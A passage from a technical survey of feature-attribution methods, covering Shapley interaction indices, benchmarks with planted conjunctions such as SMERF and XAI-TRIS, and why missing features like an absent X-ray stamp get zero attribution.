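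Oh separates these cases by measuring a feature's effect on its own, its effect in context, and the effect of all the other features. In both examples, the first input has an effect of ¼ on its own and 0 in context, but the other input raises the output by ¼ in the OR and lowers it by ¼ in the AND. The method therefore labels the first input "redundant" in the OR and "gated" in the AND. On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. Oh designed the method for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. A pixel has no fixed meaning across images, so an image would first have to be divided into meaningful parts.

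### The impossibility theorems

In the gate table, different rules share the same scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general and does not require an interaction. Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if the scores it gives a sum of models equal the sum of the scores it gives each model. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, a user who infers a model's behaviour from the scores can do no better than random guessing.

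Suppose a network has a single feature, with baseline 0 and value 2. One network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. Another's also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 at the midpoint and then falls, and it is still falling when it reaches 1 at the end. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both networks, because both outputs change by 1 overall. Yet a slightly larger value would raise the first network's output and lower the second's. A user who predicts a rise with probability $p$ whenever the score is 1 is right with probability $p$ on the first network and $1-p$ on the second, the same as if they had guessed without seeing the score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a network can be a sum of such one-feature functions.

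This is a worst-case result. In a linear model, the scores do determine the behaviour. Analysts can use the plain gradient, which is not complete, to answer questions about very small changes to the input. An analyst with a precise question can also answer it directly by running the model on many altered inputs.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how far an explanation narrows down the functions that a model could be computing. They call an explanation informative if the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex class than those that fit the prediction alone. They measure complexity by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but they are informative about functions with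 small slopes and little curvature. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is for shallow trees.

With the gates, for example, an auditor who already knew that the network only adds up its evidence could infer the half-sum from the scores ½ and ½. On regulation, Günther and colleagues conclude that developers who provide an explanation should also disclose how simple or robust the model is, or show that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave the consequences for images to later work.

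### Scores for pairs and groups

Scoring groups of features resolves the ambiguity between the gates, but the impossibility theorems still apply. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, all its interaction scores are zero and its single-feature scores are the same as before.

In a real image, the interaction between two features depends on what else is present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every subset $T$ of the other features, where $n$ is the number of features:

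$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup ij) - v(T\cup i) - v(T\cup j) + v(T)\bigr]$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) give an equivalent procedure in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. It merges the two features into one player, puts all the players in random order, and measures the interaction given the players that come before the pair.

This index is not complete, because the single scores already add up to the whole change in output and the pair scores are added on top. For AND the scores are ½, ½ and 1, which add up to 2, while the output changes by 1. The index of Dhamdhere and colleagues restores completeness. When it covers single features and pairs, each single score is the feature's effect on its own. The scores for the stamp, the marker and the pair are then (0, 0, 1) for AND, (1, 1, −1) for OR and (1, 1, −2) for XOR. An analyst can reconstruct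 each rule from its three scores.

Completeness does not settle which index to use. For single features, a short list of natural requirements, including completeness and equal treatment of equivalent features, leaves only the Shapley value. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, stress that the same requirements no longer single out one index for groups. They add another requirement, which is that the scores inside any subset of features should add up as closely as possible to the output for that subset. The choice matters as soon as a rule involves more features than the index covers. Suppose three marks count only together, and the analyst computes scores for single marks and pairs:

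| Index | Each mark | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives each mark a negative score, although no mark ever lowers the output. The negative scores only offset pair scores that would otherwise add up to too much.

For neural networks, Janizek and colleagues proposed Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives feature $i$ a score, and the second measures how much feature $j$ contributed to that score. For two different features the result is

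$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

For the continuous versions of the gates, the second derivative is constant and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so the scores are +¼ for AND, −¼ for OR, 0 for the half-sum and −½ for XOR. Each is a quarter of the corresponding interaction score in the gate table. The pair appears twice, as $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$, and the rest of each feature's Integrated Gradients score counts as its "main effect". Under AND this main effect is ¼ for each mark, although neither mark alone changes the output.

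Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which requires no retraining.

### The cost, and methods that look for a few interactions

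Scoring groups of features requires many more scores than scoring features separately. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 patches, which form 19,110 pairs and about 1.24 million groups of three. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and storing a four-byte score for each pair would take about 5 gigabytes. The scores are also slow to compute because each one is an average over many contexts. When Janizek and colleagues estimated the Shapley interaction index by sampling for a small network with 500 inputs, they projected that 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 hours.

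Newer methods avoid listing every group of features by assuming that only a few matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks the input in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. A decoder then recovers the important groups from the network's outputs, as it would recover a message. SPEX handles about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction indices managed about 20. It fails if many groups matter, and it still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features.

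In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold. They found that when a large group of features matters to a language model, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. They also tested it on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, using 60 to 85 image patches and words as features.

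XOR breaks this pattern because only the pair matters, and neither feature has any effect on average. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so neither feature gives it a useful first split. ProxySPEX could therefore easily miss a planted XOR, while SPEX does not need an interaction's subgroups to have effects.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also use trees, then estimate and correct the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and they used it with only 2,048 runs to explain how an image-text network matched a picture to a caption. The correction works best for single features. For groups of up to $k$ features, its variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs, so they advise using it in large problems only when the runs far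 outnumber $n^{k-1}$. For groups of three among 196 patches, $n^{k-1}$ is 38,416.

### Drawing a pair on an image

A heatmap has one colour for each place, but an interaction involves two or more places. Drawing lines between all pairs of patches to show their interactions would cover the picture. An analyst can instead list only the strongest groups, or pick one patch and map its interactions with the others, which takes 196 maps to cover the whole image.

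Kang and colleagues gave a vision-language model a photograph of a dog and a basketball, and it answered that the dog was playing with the ball. SHAP highlighted the patches with the dog and those with the ball. SPEX also found a positive interaction between the two, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which suggests that those parts were partly redundant. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading such interactions by hand can be slow and that better visualisations are needed.

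*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) starts from an important pixel, uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact with it, and grows these into sets, using a segmentation of the image to keep each set within one region. It then scores five sets and combines the scores, so the result is again a single saliency map.

In tests on ImageNet photographs and bird pictures, the method's maps were sparser and more faithful than those of other interaction methods. However, its segmentation makes it harder to group a stamp in one corner and a side marker in another into one set. The method also keeps only pairs whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, so with a positive threshold it would miss OR and XOR, whose second derivatives are negative. Even if it grouped the stamp and the marker, the combined map would show two bright marks, as the map for the half-sum does.

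## Planted conjunctions: the experiments

To plant a conjunction, an experimenter puts several objects into each image and labels the image by a rule about them. The objects have definite positions, so the share-of-heat score works here as it did for watermarks. But AND, OR and a half-sum can all produce the same map, so even a perfect score would not reveal the rule. The image experiments therefore test the easier question of whether the heat falls on the objects the rule uses.

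### Two boxes and a letter

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, start with a network that detects baseball bats by looking for a hitter and a glove. An evaluator who expects a saliency map to highlight the bat would mark a correct map as wrong. To avoid this error, Kim and colleagues built SMERF, a benchmark in which they choose the rule and train a network to follow it.

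The images are 64 by 64 pixels, black, with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or "buckets". Seven rules turn the combinations into labels:

| Rule | The label is 1 if | Buckets with a label |
|---|---|---|
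| One box | the large box is present | 12 |
| Letter | the letter is B | 8 |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | 12 |
| Conditional 1 | with the small box: the large box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 |
| Conditional 2 | with the large box: the small box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 |
| Conditional 3 | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the large box is present | 10 |
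| Conditional 4 | with the large box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present | 10 |

Some buckets have no label because the rule depends on a letter that the image lacks. Kim and colleagues left these out of the training data.

They trained a separate convolutional network for each rule and tested it on new images from every bucket. Accuracy was at least 90% in every bucket and close to 100% in most. Many buckets differ by a single object, so a network that is right in all of them changes its answer when a decisive object appears and keeps it when an irrelevant one does. The high accuracy therefore also confirms that the networks rely on the decisive objects.

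A map's score is the share of its total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and the map succeeds if this share exceeds 0.5. A second score is the share on irrelevant objects, and the rest is on the background. Kim and colleagues also report the more common overlap score, which takes as many of the brightest pixels as the relevant object has and measures the fraction that fall on that object. They prefer the shares because the overlap score can miss attribution on irrelevant objects. If every pixel of the relevant object scores 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant one scores 0.8, the overlap score is perfect, although in their example the irrelevant object has 24% of the attribution.

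### A conditional rule, bucket by bucket

In "Conditional 2", the large box plays the part that the side marker played in the stamp-or-lesion rule, since it determines which other object counts. The ten labelled buckets, with the objects that a correct map should and should not highlight, are:

| Objects in the image | Label | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | letter | none |
| B | 1 | letter | none |
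| Small box, A | 0 | letter | small box |
| Small box, B | 1 | letter | small box |
| Large box | 0 | large box | none |
| Large box, A | 0 | large box | letter |
| Large box, B | 0 | large box | letter |
| Both boxes | 1 | both boxes | none |
| Both boxes, A | 1 | both boxes | letter |
| Both boxes, B | 1 | both boxes | letter |

On the image with the large box and a B, 13 of the 15 method variants that Kim and colleagues tested had their lowest score, and most put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

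Some attribution on the letter is defensible. Suppose that a method explains the probability of label 1, and let $u$ be the network's output for an empty image. The output is 0 for the large box alone, 1 for the B alone, and 0 for both. The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-u)+(0-0)\bigr] = \frac{1-u}{2} \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0-u)+(0-1)\bigr] = -\frac{1+u}{2}$$

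so the box's share of the attribution is $(1+u)/2$. If $u$ is 0, the share is exactly one half and the map fails, although the calculation contains no error. The empty image is one of the two buckets without a label, so training did not fix $u$. The share on the box cannot fall below one half, however, so the Shapley value does not excuse a method that puts more attribution on the letter than on the box. On the network's raw scores the numbers could differ.

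The image with both boxes and a B has the opposite problem, because a map can pass without showing the conjunction. Removing the large box leaves the label at 1, since the B can substitute for it. Only removing the small box changes the label, so occlusion would highlight the small box alone. That map passes because the score sums the attribution over both boxes and does not require each box to have some.

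### Most methods pass the simple rules only

On the "one box" and "letter" rules, most methods put on average more than half of the attribution on the relevant object. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation.

The black background probably explains part of this difference. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and input times gradient both give black pixels zero attribution. All the attribution then falls on the objects, so an image whose only object is the relevant one gets a perfect score whatever the network has learned. The four methods that did badly do not multiply by the input, so they can spread attribution over the black area.

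Images with more objects are therefore a better test, and all methods did worse on them even when the rule stayed the same. Part of the attribution moved from the relevant object to the irrelevant ones. Only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded on both simple rules in every bucket that contained both kinds of object.

On the other five rules, the share on relevant objects fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT narrowly reached the 0.5 threshold on average, but their scores varied widely between buckets. For "Conditional 2", the letter determines the output when the small box is present without the large one, and most methods succeeded in a bucket of this kind. Every method failed in two buckets with the large box, one with the small box and one without it.

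Only one combination of method and rule, the epsilon variant of relevance propagation on the "both boxes" rule, succeeded in every bucket with both relevant and irrelevant objects. This result is limited because only two buckets qualify under that rule, those with both boxes and a letter. A lone box counts as neither relevant nor irrelevant, so the score leaves out the images on which AND and OR give different labels.

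Someone who did not know the rule could not have inferred it from the maps. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods in the test, highlighted essentially every object under all seven rules. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for networks whose rule did not use it in that image. The gradient, DeepLIFT and another variant of relevance propagation also highlighted every object to some degree.

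Saliency maps highlighted the translucent watermarks of Clark and colleagues whether or not the network had learned to use them. SMERF's white shapes on black stand out at least as much, so its maps may partly reflect how visible the objects are.

### Other networks and other backgrounds

Kim and colleagues used a larger network for the complex rules than for the simple ones, because smaller networks could not learn the complex rules to near-perfect accuracy. The drop in scores could therefore have come from the larger network instead of the rules. They repeated the experiment with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard architectures, and both the average and the worst scores again dropped for the complex rules.

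They also trained networks on images altered to fool them, which makes networks more robust. Earlier research had suggested that the gradients of robust networks are better at ignoring irrelevant objects. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad improved on the simple rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex rules.

Another check replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still reached 93% to 99% accuracy, but every method scored far below the threshold in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules. Moving from simple to complex rules lowered the scores less than it did on the black background, probably because the scores were already low. Random-noise backgrounds also lowered the worst scores, but by less than the stadiums did.

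SMERF therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how well the maps work on photographs. It does not test whether scoring pairs would help, because all 15 variants score each pixel separately.

### Tetrominoes that move, multiply or combine

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris, in noisy grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each problem had 40,000 images and two classes, and the shapes were a T and an L. An image is a weighted sum of a shape pattern $a$ and a background $\eta$:

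$$x = \alpha\,a + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

They used four rules:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them.
- **Moved or rotated:** the T or L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** every image has both shapes, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match, so neither shape alone says anything about it.

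The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise, or photographs from ImageNet. For each rule and background, the researchers raised $\alpha$ until the average accuracy was at least 80%. They trained a linear model (for the linear rule only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The last two solved XOR with 99.9% to 100% accuracy. The researchers then compared 16 attribution methods with four kinds of map that do not use the network: random values, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters.

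One of their scores is a common one, the share of attribution that falls inside the shapes. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to land on the shapes, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

No method was best in every setting, and popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. On the XOR images with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods, and it did the same on the moved or rotated shapes. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that estimate the signal each neuron responds to, did best on XOR for the fully connected network. Clark, Wilming and Haufe expected this, because those methods tend to recover the whole pattern and an XOR image contains both shapes.

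The edge detectors probably did well because tetrominoes have sharp, straight outlines. However, the earth mover's score did not favour outlines. In a check on idealised maps, a bare outline scored worst of four ways to highlight the right shape. The high $\alpha$ needed for moved or rotated shapes made them unusually prominent, and the researchers advise caution about those results.

None of the 16 methods assigns importance to pairs of pixels, and a method could score well without revealing the XOR. The correct map for the linear, multiplicative and XOR problems marks the same pixels, all those that either shape can occupy. A perfect map would therefore look the same for a network that detects a T or an L as for one that detects whether the two match.

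### When the answer key describes the data

SMERF bases its ground truth on how the trained network behaves in each bucket, while XAI-TRIS bases it on how the researchers made the images. A network may ignore some of the informative pixels or use other pixels, so a low XAI-TRIS score can reflect the network as well as the saliency method.

An accurate XOR network cannot ignore either shape, but it can rely on just a corner of each. The share-of-attribution score allows for this because it does not require attribution on every pixel of a shape. Smoothed noise is a harder problem. Neighbouring pixels carry similar values, so a network can use the noise just outside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise inside it. The outside pixels then act as suppressors, and the score counts attribution on them as an error even though the network's output depends on them.

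Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show this with three numbers. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class by whether their signs match, as in XOR. The model observes $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The ideal classifier uses $x_3$ to cancel the noise and takes the sign of

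$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

For $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = -1$ and $d = 0.5$, the inputs are 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, and the output is −1. The gradients are −1, 1 and 2, so $x_3$ has the largest gradient even though it contains no information about the class. This gradient is still correct about the model. Changing only $x_3$ from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the output from −1 to 0.

PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation of the network near one input, such as LIME's. It then replaces each weight with a measure of how strongly the feature varies with the approximation's output over similar training examples. In the toy case, the scores become proportional to −1, 1 and 0. These scores help a reader find which features carry class information, but they would mislead an auditor who wants to know which features the model relies on, because $x_3$ scores zero although the model uses it.

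On XAI-TRIS images and a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR and on moved or rotated shapes, except when those shapes were in smoothed noise, where the edge detectors did as well or better. The edge detectors did not keep this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, whose edges are less clear. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to minimise the distance from the known correct answer on a separate set of images. A real user has no such answer to tune against, so PatternLocal would probably do worse in practice. It also does not score pairs of pixels.

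### Every possible input to a logic gate

Schwenke and Atzmueller used logical formulas instead of images, for which they could generate every possible combination of input values. Each formula has one or more AND, OR or XOR gates, in most cases with another gate that combines their results. XOR here means that exactly one input is positive. They made 21 datasets, each with a few inputs that never affect the label. They trained small transformers and convolutional networks, about 75% of which reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those.

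An input pattern often has a smallest set of inputs that determines the label. When an AND is true, this set contains all its inputs, but a single negative input is enough to make it false. The researchers counted an error whenever a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. For each method, they left negative scores unchanged, set them to zero, or took their absolute values, whichever gave the fewest errors.

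They then tested whether the scores contain enough information to reproduce the network's answers. They averaged each method's scores over many inputs and used the averages as weights to predict the output. One version uses an average for each input value at each position, and another uses an average for each pair of values at each pair of positions. The table gives results for six of the 14 methods, averaged over the datasets.

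| Method | Patterns with an error | Outputs predicted from single values | Outputs predicted from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 50% | 63% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 58% | 62% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45% | 51% | 67% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Transformer attention weights | 48% | 60% | 76% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52% | 53% | 61% |

Integrated Gradients made the fewest errors, but it still scored a needed input below an irrelevant one in about a quarter of the patterns. XOR was hard for every method, and the gate table helps explain why. Where XOR gives both marks a Shapley value of zero, even slight noise on an irrelevant input is enough to push its score above theirs.

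Using pairs improved predictions by 8 percentage points on average across the 14 methods, though three methods did worse. This gain is weak evidence for the value of interaction scores, because only four of the methods can score pairs directly. For the other ten, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single scores into a grid of pairs, so the improvement must come from recording which values occur together across many inputs. SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions, gained about as much as the average method. A table of pairs also can't represent an XOR of four inputs, which needs scores for groups of four.

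A further test exposed a weakness in evaluations that delete low-scoring inputs. The researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, retrained networks on what was left, and compared their accuracy with the accuracy logically achievable from the remaining values. The retrained networks exceeded this by 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and by 54 for a variant of Grad-CAM. Guessing the masked values from their probabilities explained only part of the difference, so the pattern of masks must have contained information about the class.

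As in XAI-TRIS, the task defines the correct attribution. But even a network with perfect accuracy outputs real numbers, not exact zeros and ones, and an input irrelevant to the task can shift these slightly without changing the label. Some attribution on irrelevant inputs may therefore be accurate. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this, but argue that users will still expect the needed inputs to score highest.

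### True functions and fitted models

Oh ran every test twice to separate the explanation method's errors from the model's. In the first run, Oh used the formula that generated the data as the model, so any error had to come from the explanation. In the second, Oh fitted a random forest, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to 3,000 noisy samples from the formula.

The eight scenarios each had eight input features. One formula was purely additive, and the others included products of two or three features, an XOR and a conditional rule that equals $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5 > 0.5$ and $x_1$ otherwise. For each prediction, a method ranked all 28 pairs of features. Its score was the share of its top $k$ pairs that truly interact, where $k$ is the total number of truly interacting pairs.

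| Model | Shapley interaction scores | Tree-specific interaction scores | Oh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | not applicable | 0.86 |

Scoring pairs helped here. The scores identified the interacting pairs almost without error on the true formula and did only slightly worse on the fitted models. Some of that drop came from the models, since random forests learned small interactions that were not in the formula. The lower figures for Oh's method come mainly from sampling noise in formulas with several interactions. Friedman's H, an older statistic that measures interactions over a whole dataset, was perfect on the true formula and the random forest but fell to 0.54 on the boosted trees and 0.15 on the neural network.

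Running both tests also guards against blaming a method for what a model has learned. When Oh made one feature a near-copy of another, the fitted models relied mainly on one of them. For the boosted trees, the method labelled the copy "inactive" in 72% of cases. Under an answer key based on the data, that label would be an error, although it describes the model correctly.

Finding the interacting pair is easier than determining how its members interact. Oh tried to infer the type of interaction from a feature's own score and its pair score with another feature. This worked in at least 99% of cases where the other feature amplified or reversed the effect, or made no difference to it. But it never distinguished a feature that the other made redundant from one that the other switched off, because the two cases can have equal interaction scores. Adding the combined attribution of all the remaining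 features raised overall accuracy from about 50% to between 88% and 91%.

Oh used tabular data rather than images, and the main tests had only eight features. To test scale, Oh hid five interacting pairs among up to 200 features, about as many as the patches in a 14 by 14 grid. With 200 features, the tree-specific scores ranked 74% of the true pairs in the top five. Oh's method, which first narrows the features to twelve candidates, found 61%, even though the twelve included all ten interacting features.

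## Why a missing feature receives no score

In the last of the four X-ray shortcuts, the general hospital stamps its images and the cancer centre does not, so an empty corner counts as evidence of cancer. Stamps, blurs and conjunctions all add something to the image that a map can highlight, even if badly, but most attribution methods automatically give a score of zero to a feature that is absent, such as the missing stamp.

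### The zero in the formulas

Suppose the empty corner is black, stored as 0. Input times gradient then gives every corner pixel a score of 0, however large its gradient. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does the same, because its factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 − 0. Ancona and colleagues point out that relevance propagation also has an implicit baseline of zero.

The Shapley value with a single baseline image is also 0 for a pixel that matches the baseline, because replacing a value with an identical one never changes the output.

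For SHAP, this zero is an explicit requirement called missingness. Lundberg and Lee give each feature an indicator $z_i$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and require that

$$z_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the same rule in terms of the baseline: if $x_i = x'_i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.

In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), a "missing" feature is one whose value is unknown, marked by an indicator of 0. A radiologist who looks at an empty corner knows that it has no stamp. But unknown pixels are usually replaced with black, and an empty corner is already black. The rule that missing features score zero therefore gives zero to evidence that the network uses.

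### Dark objects

The same formulas hide objects that are present but dark. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that when a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values never highlights the ball. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an Integrated Gradients map of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin photographs because dark colour is a sign of melanoma and a dark lesion would get almost no score.

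A different baseline solves the cases of the ball, the whale and the lesion. These features are in the image, so their pixels can receive a score once the baseline has another colour. For a missing stamp, a new baseline helps only under certain conditions, which a small example illustrates.

### An all-black image

Take an image of $N$ black pixels and a model that detects whether there is no stamp anywhere:

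$$f(x) = 1 - \max_i x_i$$

The output is 1 for the black image and 0 as soon as any pixel is white.

A black baseline is identical to the image, so the model's output is the same for both. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and each score is 0. The map is blank even though the model's confidence in its answer is 1.

With a white baseline, the baseline output is 0 and the scores must add up to 1. The output stays at 0 as long as any white pixel remains, so "no stamp anywhere" is in effect a conjunction of $N$ absences. The Shapley value splits the credit for a conjunction equally, so each pixel scores $1/N$. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 0.00002, and the map is flat.

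Integrated Gradients has an extra difficulty because all pixels are equally bright along the straight path from white to black, and the maximum has no defined gradient at a tie. Software that splits the gradient evenly among the tied pixels also gives each pixel $1/N$. Software that assigns it all to one pixel gives that pixel a score of 1, and the map shows a single bright dot in an arbitrary place.

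A second model outputs $1 - x_7$, so its output depends only on how dark pixel 7 is. A third outputs the average darkness, $1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$. The table gives the Shapley values of all three models for the black image. The baseline in the last column is a black image with a white 400-pixel stamp covering pixel 7.

| Model | Black baseline | White baseline | Stamped baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
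| No stamp anywhere | 0 | $1/N$ on every pixel | 1/400 on each stamp pixel |
| Pixel 7 is dark | 0 | 1 on pixel 7 | 1 on pixel 7 |
| Average darkness | 0 | $1/N$ on every pixel | $1/N$ on each stamp pixel |

The white baseline works perfectly for the model that checks one fixed place. It does not distinguish the model that detects "no stamp anywhere" from the model that computes average darkness, although a single white pixel lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0 and the second's by only $1/N$. The stamped baseline highlights the place where the stamp would have been, but the maps of these two models are again identical after rescaling.

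### What another baseline can repair

A baseline can reveal a missing feature if it contains that feature. But an analyst who builds a baseline with the stamp must already suspect the stamp, and could instead paste it onto the image and run the network again. A plain white baseline doesn't require that suspicion, but it gives a score of zero to a white stamp that is present. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also describes a baseline that sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual value, which for the all-black image is the white baseline again.

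Changing the baseline also changes what the scores explain. Sarpong and Commey show this with the AND rule $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. Both results are correct for their own baselines. Likewise, the blank map correctly shows that a black image does not differ from a black baseline, but it does not explain why the network reports cancer.

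Averaging over many real images avoids choosing a single colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) does this for Integrated Gradients, so that no pixel value is unimportant from the start. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $E[x_i]$ its average in the reference data. For the model $1 - x_7$ on the black image, the score of pixel 7 is −1 × (0 − $E[x_7]$), which is the pixel's average brightness. If 30% of the reference images have a white stamp there and the rest are black, the score is 0.3. If all the reference images come from the cancer centre, which uses no stamps, it is 0.

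This is an improvement because the analyst needs only a reference set that happens to include stamped images. It works less well for a feature that can appear anywhere, because the heat falls in a different place for each reference image and averaging spreads it over the whole map.

### What the plain gradient can show

The plain gradient has no baseline and is not multiplied by the pixel's value, so it can be large at a black pixel. For the output $1 - x_7$, it is −1 at pixel 7 and 0 elsewhere. The minus sign means that brightening the pixel would lower the output, so its darkness counts in favour of the class. Maps that show absolute values lose that sign.

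The gradient registers only small changes, however. Consider a detector that ignores pixel 7 until it is brighter than mid-grey:

$$f(x) = 1 - 2\max(0,\; x_7 - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Changing pixel 7 from black to white lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is 0 when the pixel is black. Detectors inside a network often behave this way because a ReLU unit passes no gradient back when its input is below zero. Integrated Gradients with a white baseline still gives the black pixel a score of 1.

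Some gradient maps do mark places where evidence could have been. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images by stacking two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a meaningless pattern. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed an answer. Yet the gradient highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

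Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map of one image also marks where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it can occur even in a network of unlimited width trained on a simplified version of the data. In that network, the gradient is equally large in every block that can hold the signal and zero in all other blocks.

They count leakage as a failure because they want the map to show the evidence in the image at hand. Leakage could be useful for a missing stamp, because the gradient would mark the empty corner. But the map would also highlight places that hold evidence, so the reader could not tell them from the empty corner.

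In general, the gradient is also an unreliable way to rank pixels by importance. On two sets of photographs, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the networks trained on those with the smallest gradients predicted the class better.

### Pertinent negatives

An analyst can search for an addition to an image that would change the prediction, instead of scoring the image's pixels. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues took this idea from medicine in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). A patient with a cough and fever but no chills or sputum probably has flu rather than pneumonia. Doctors call the missing chills and sputum pertinent negatives because their absence supports the diagnosis.

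For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, their method looks for the smallest addition $\delta$ that makes another class win:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Bigl\{F_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t}F_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Bigr\} + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

$F_i$ is the score of class $i$. The first term falls as another class overtakes $t$, until its lead reaches $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition faint and limit it to few pixels. The last term penalises unrealistic results using an autoencoder (AE), a network that compresses typical images and restores them. The method can only brighten pixels.

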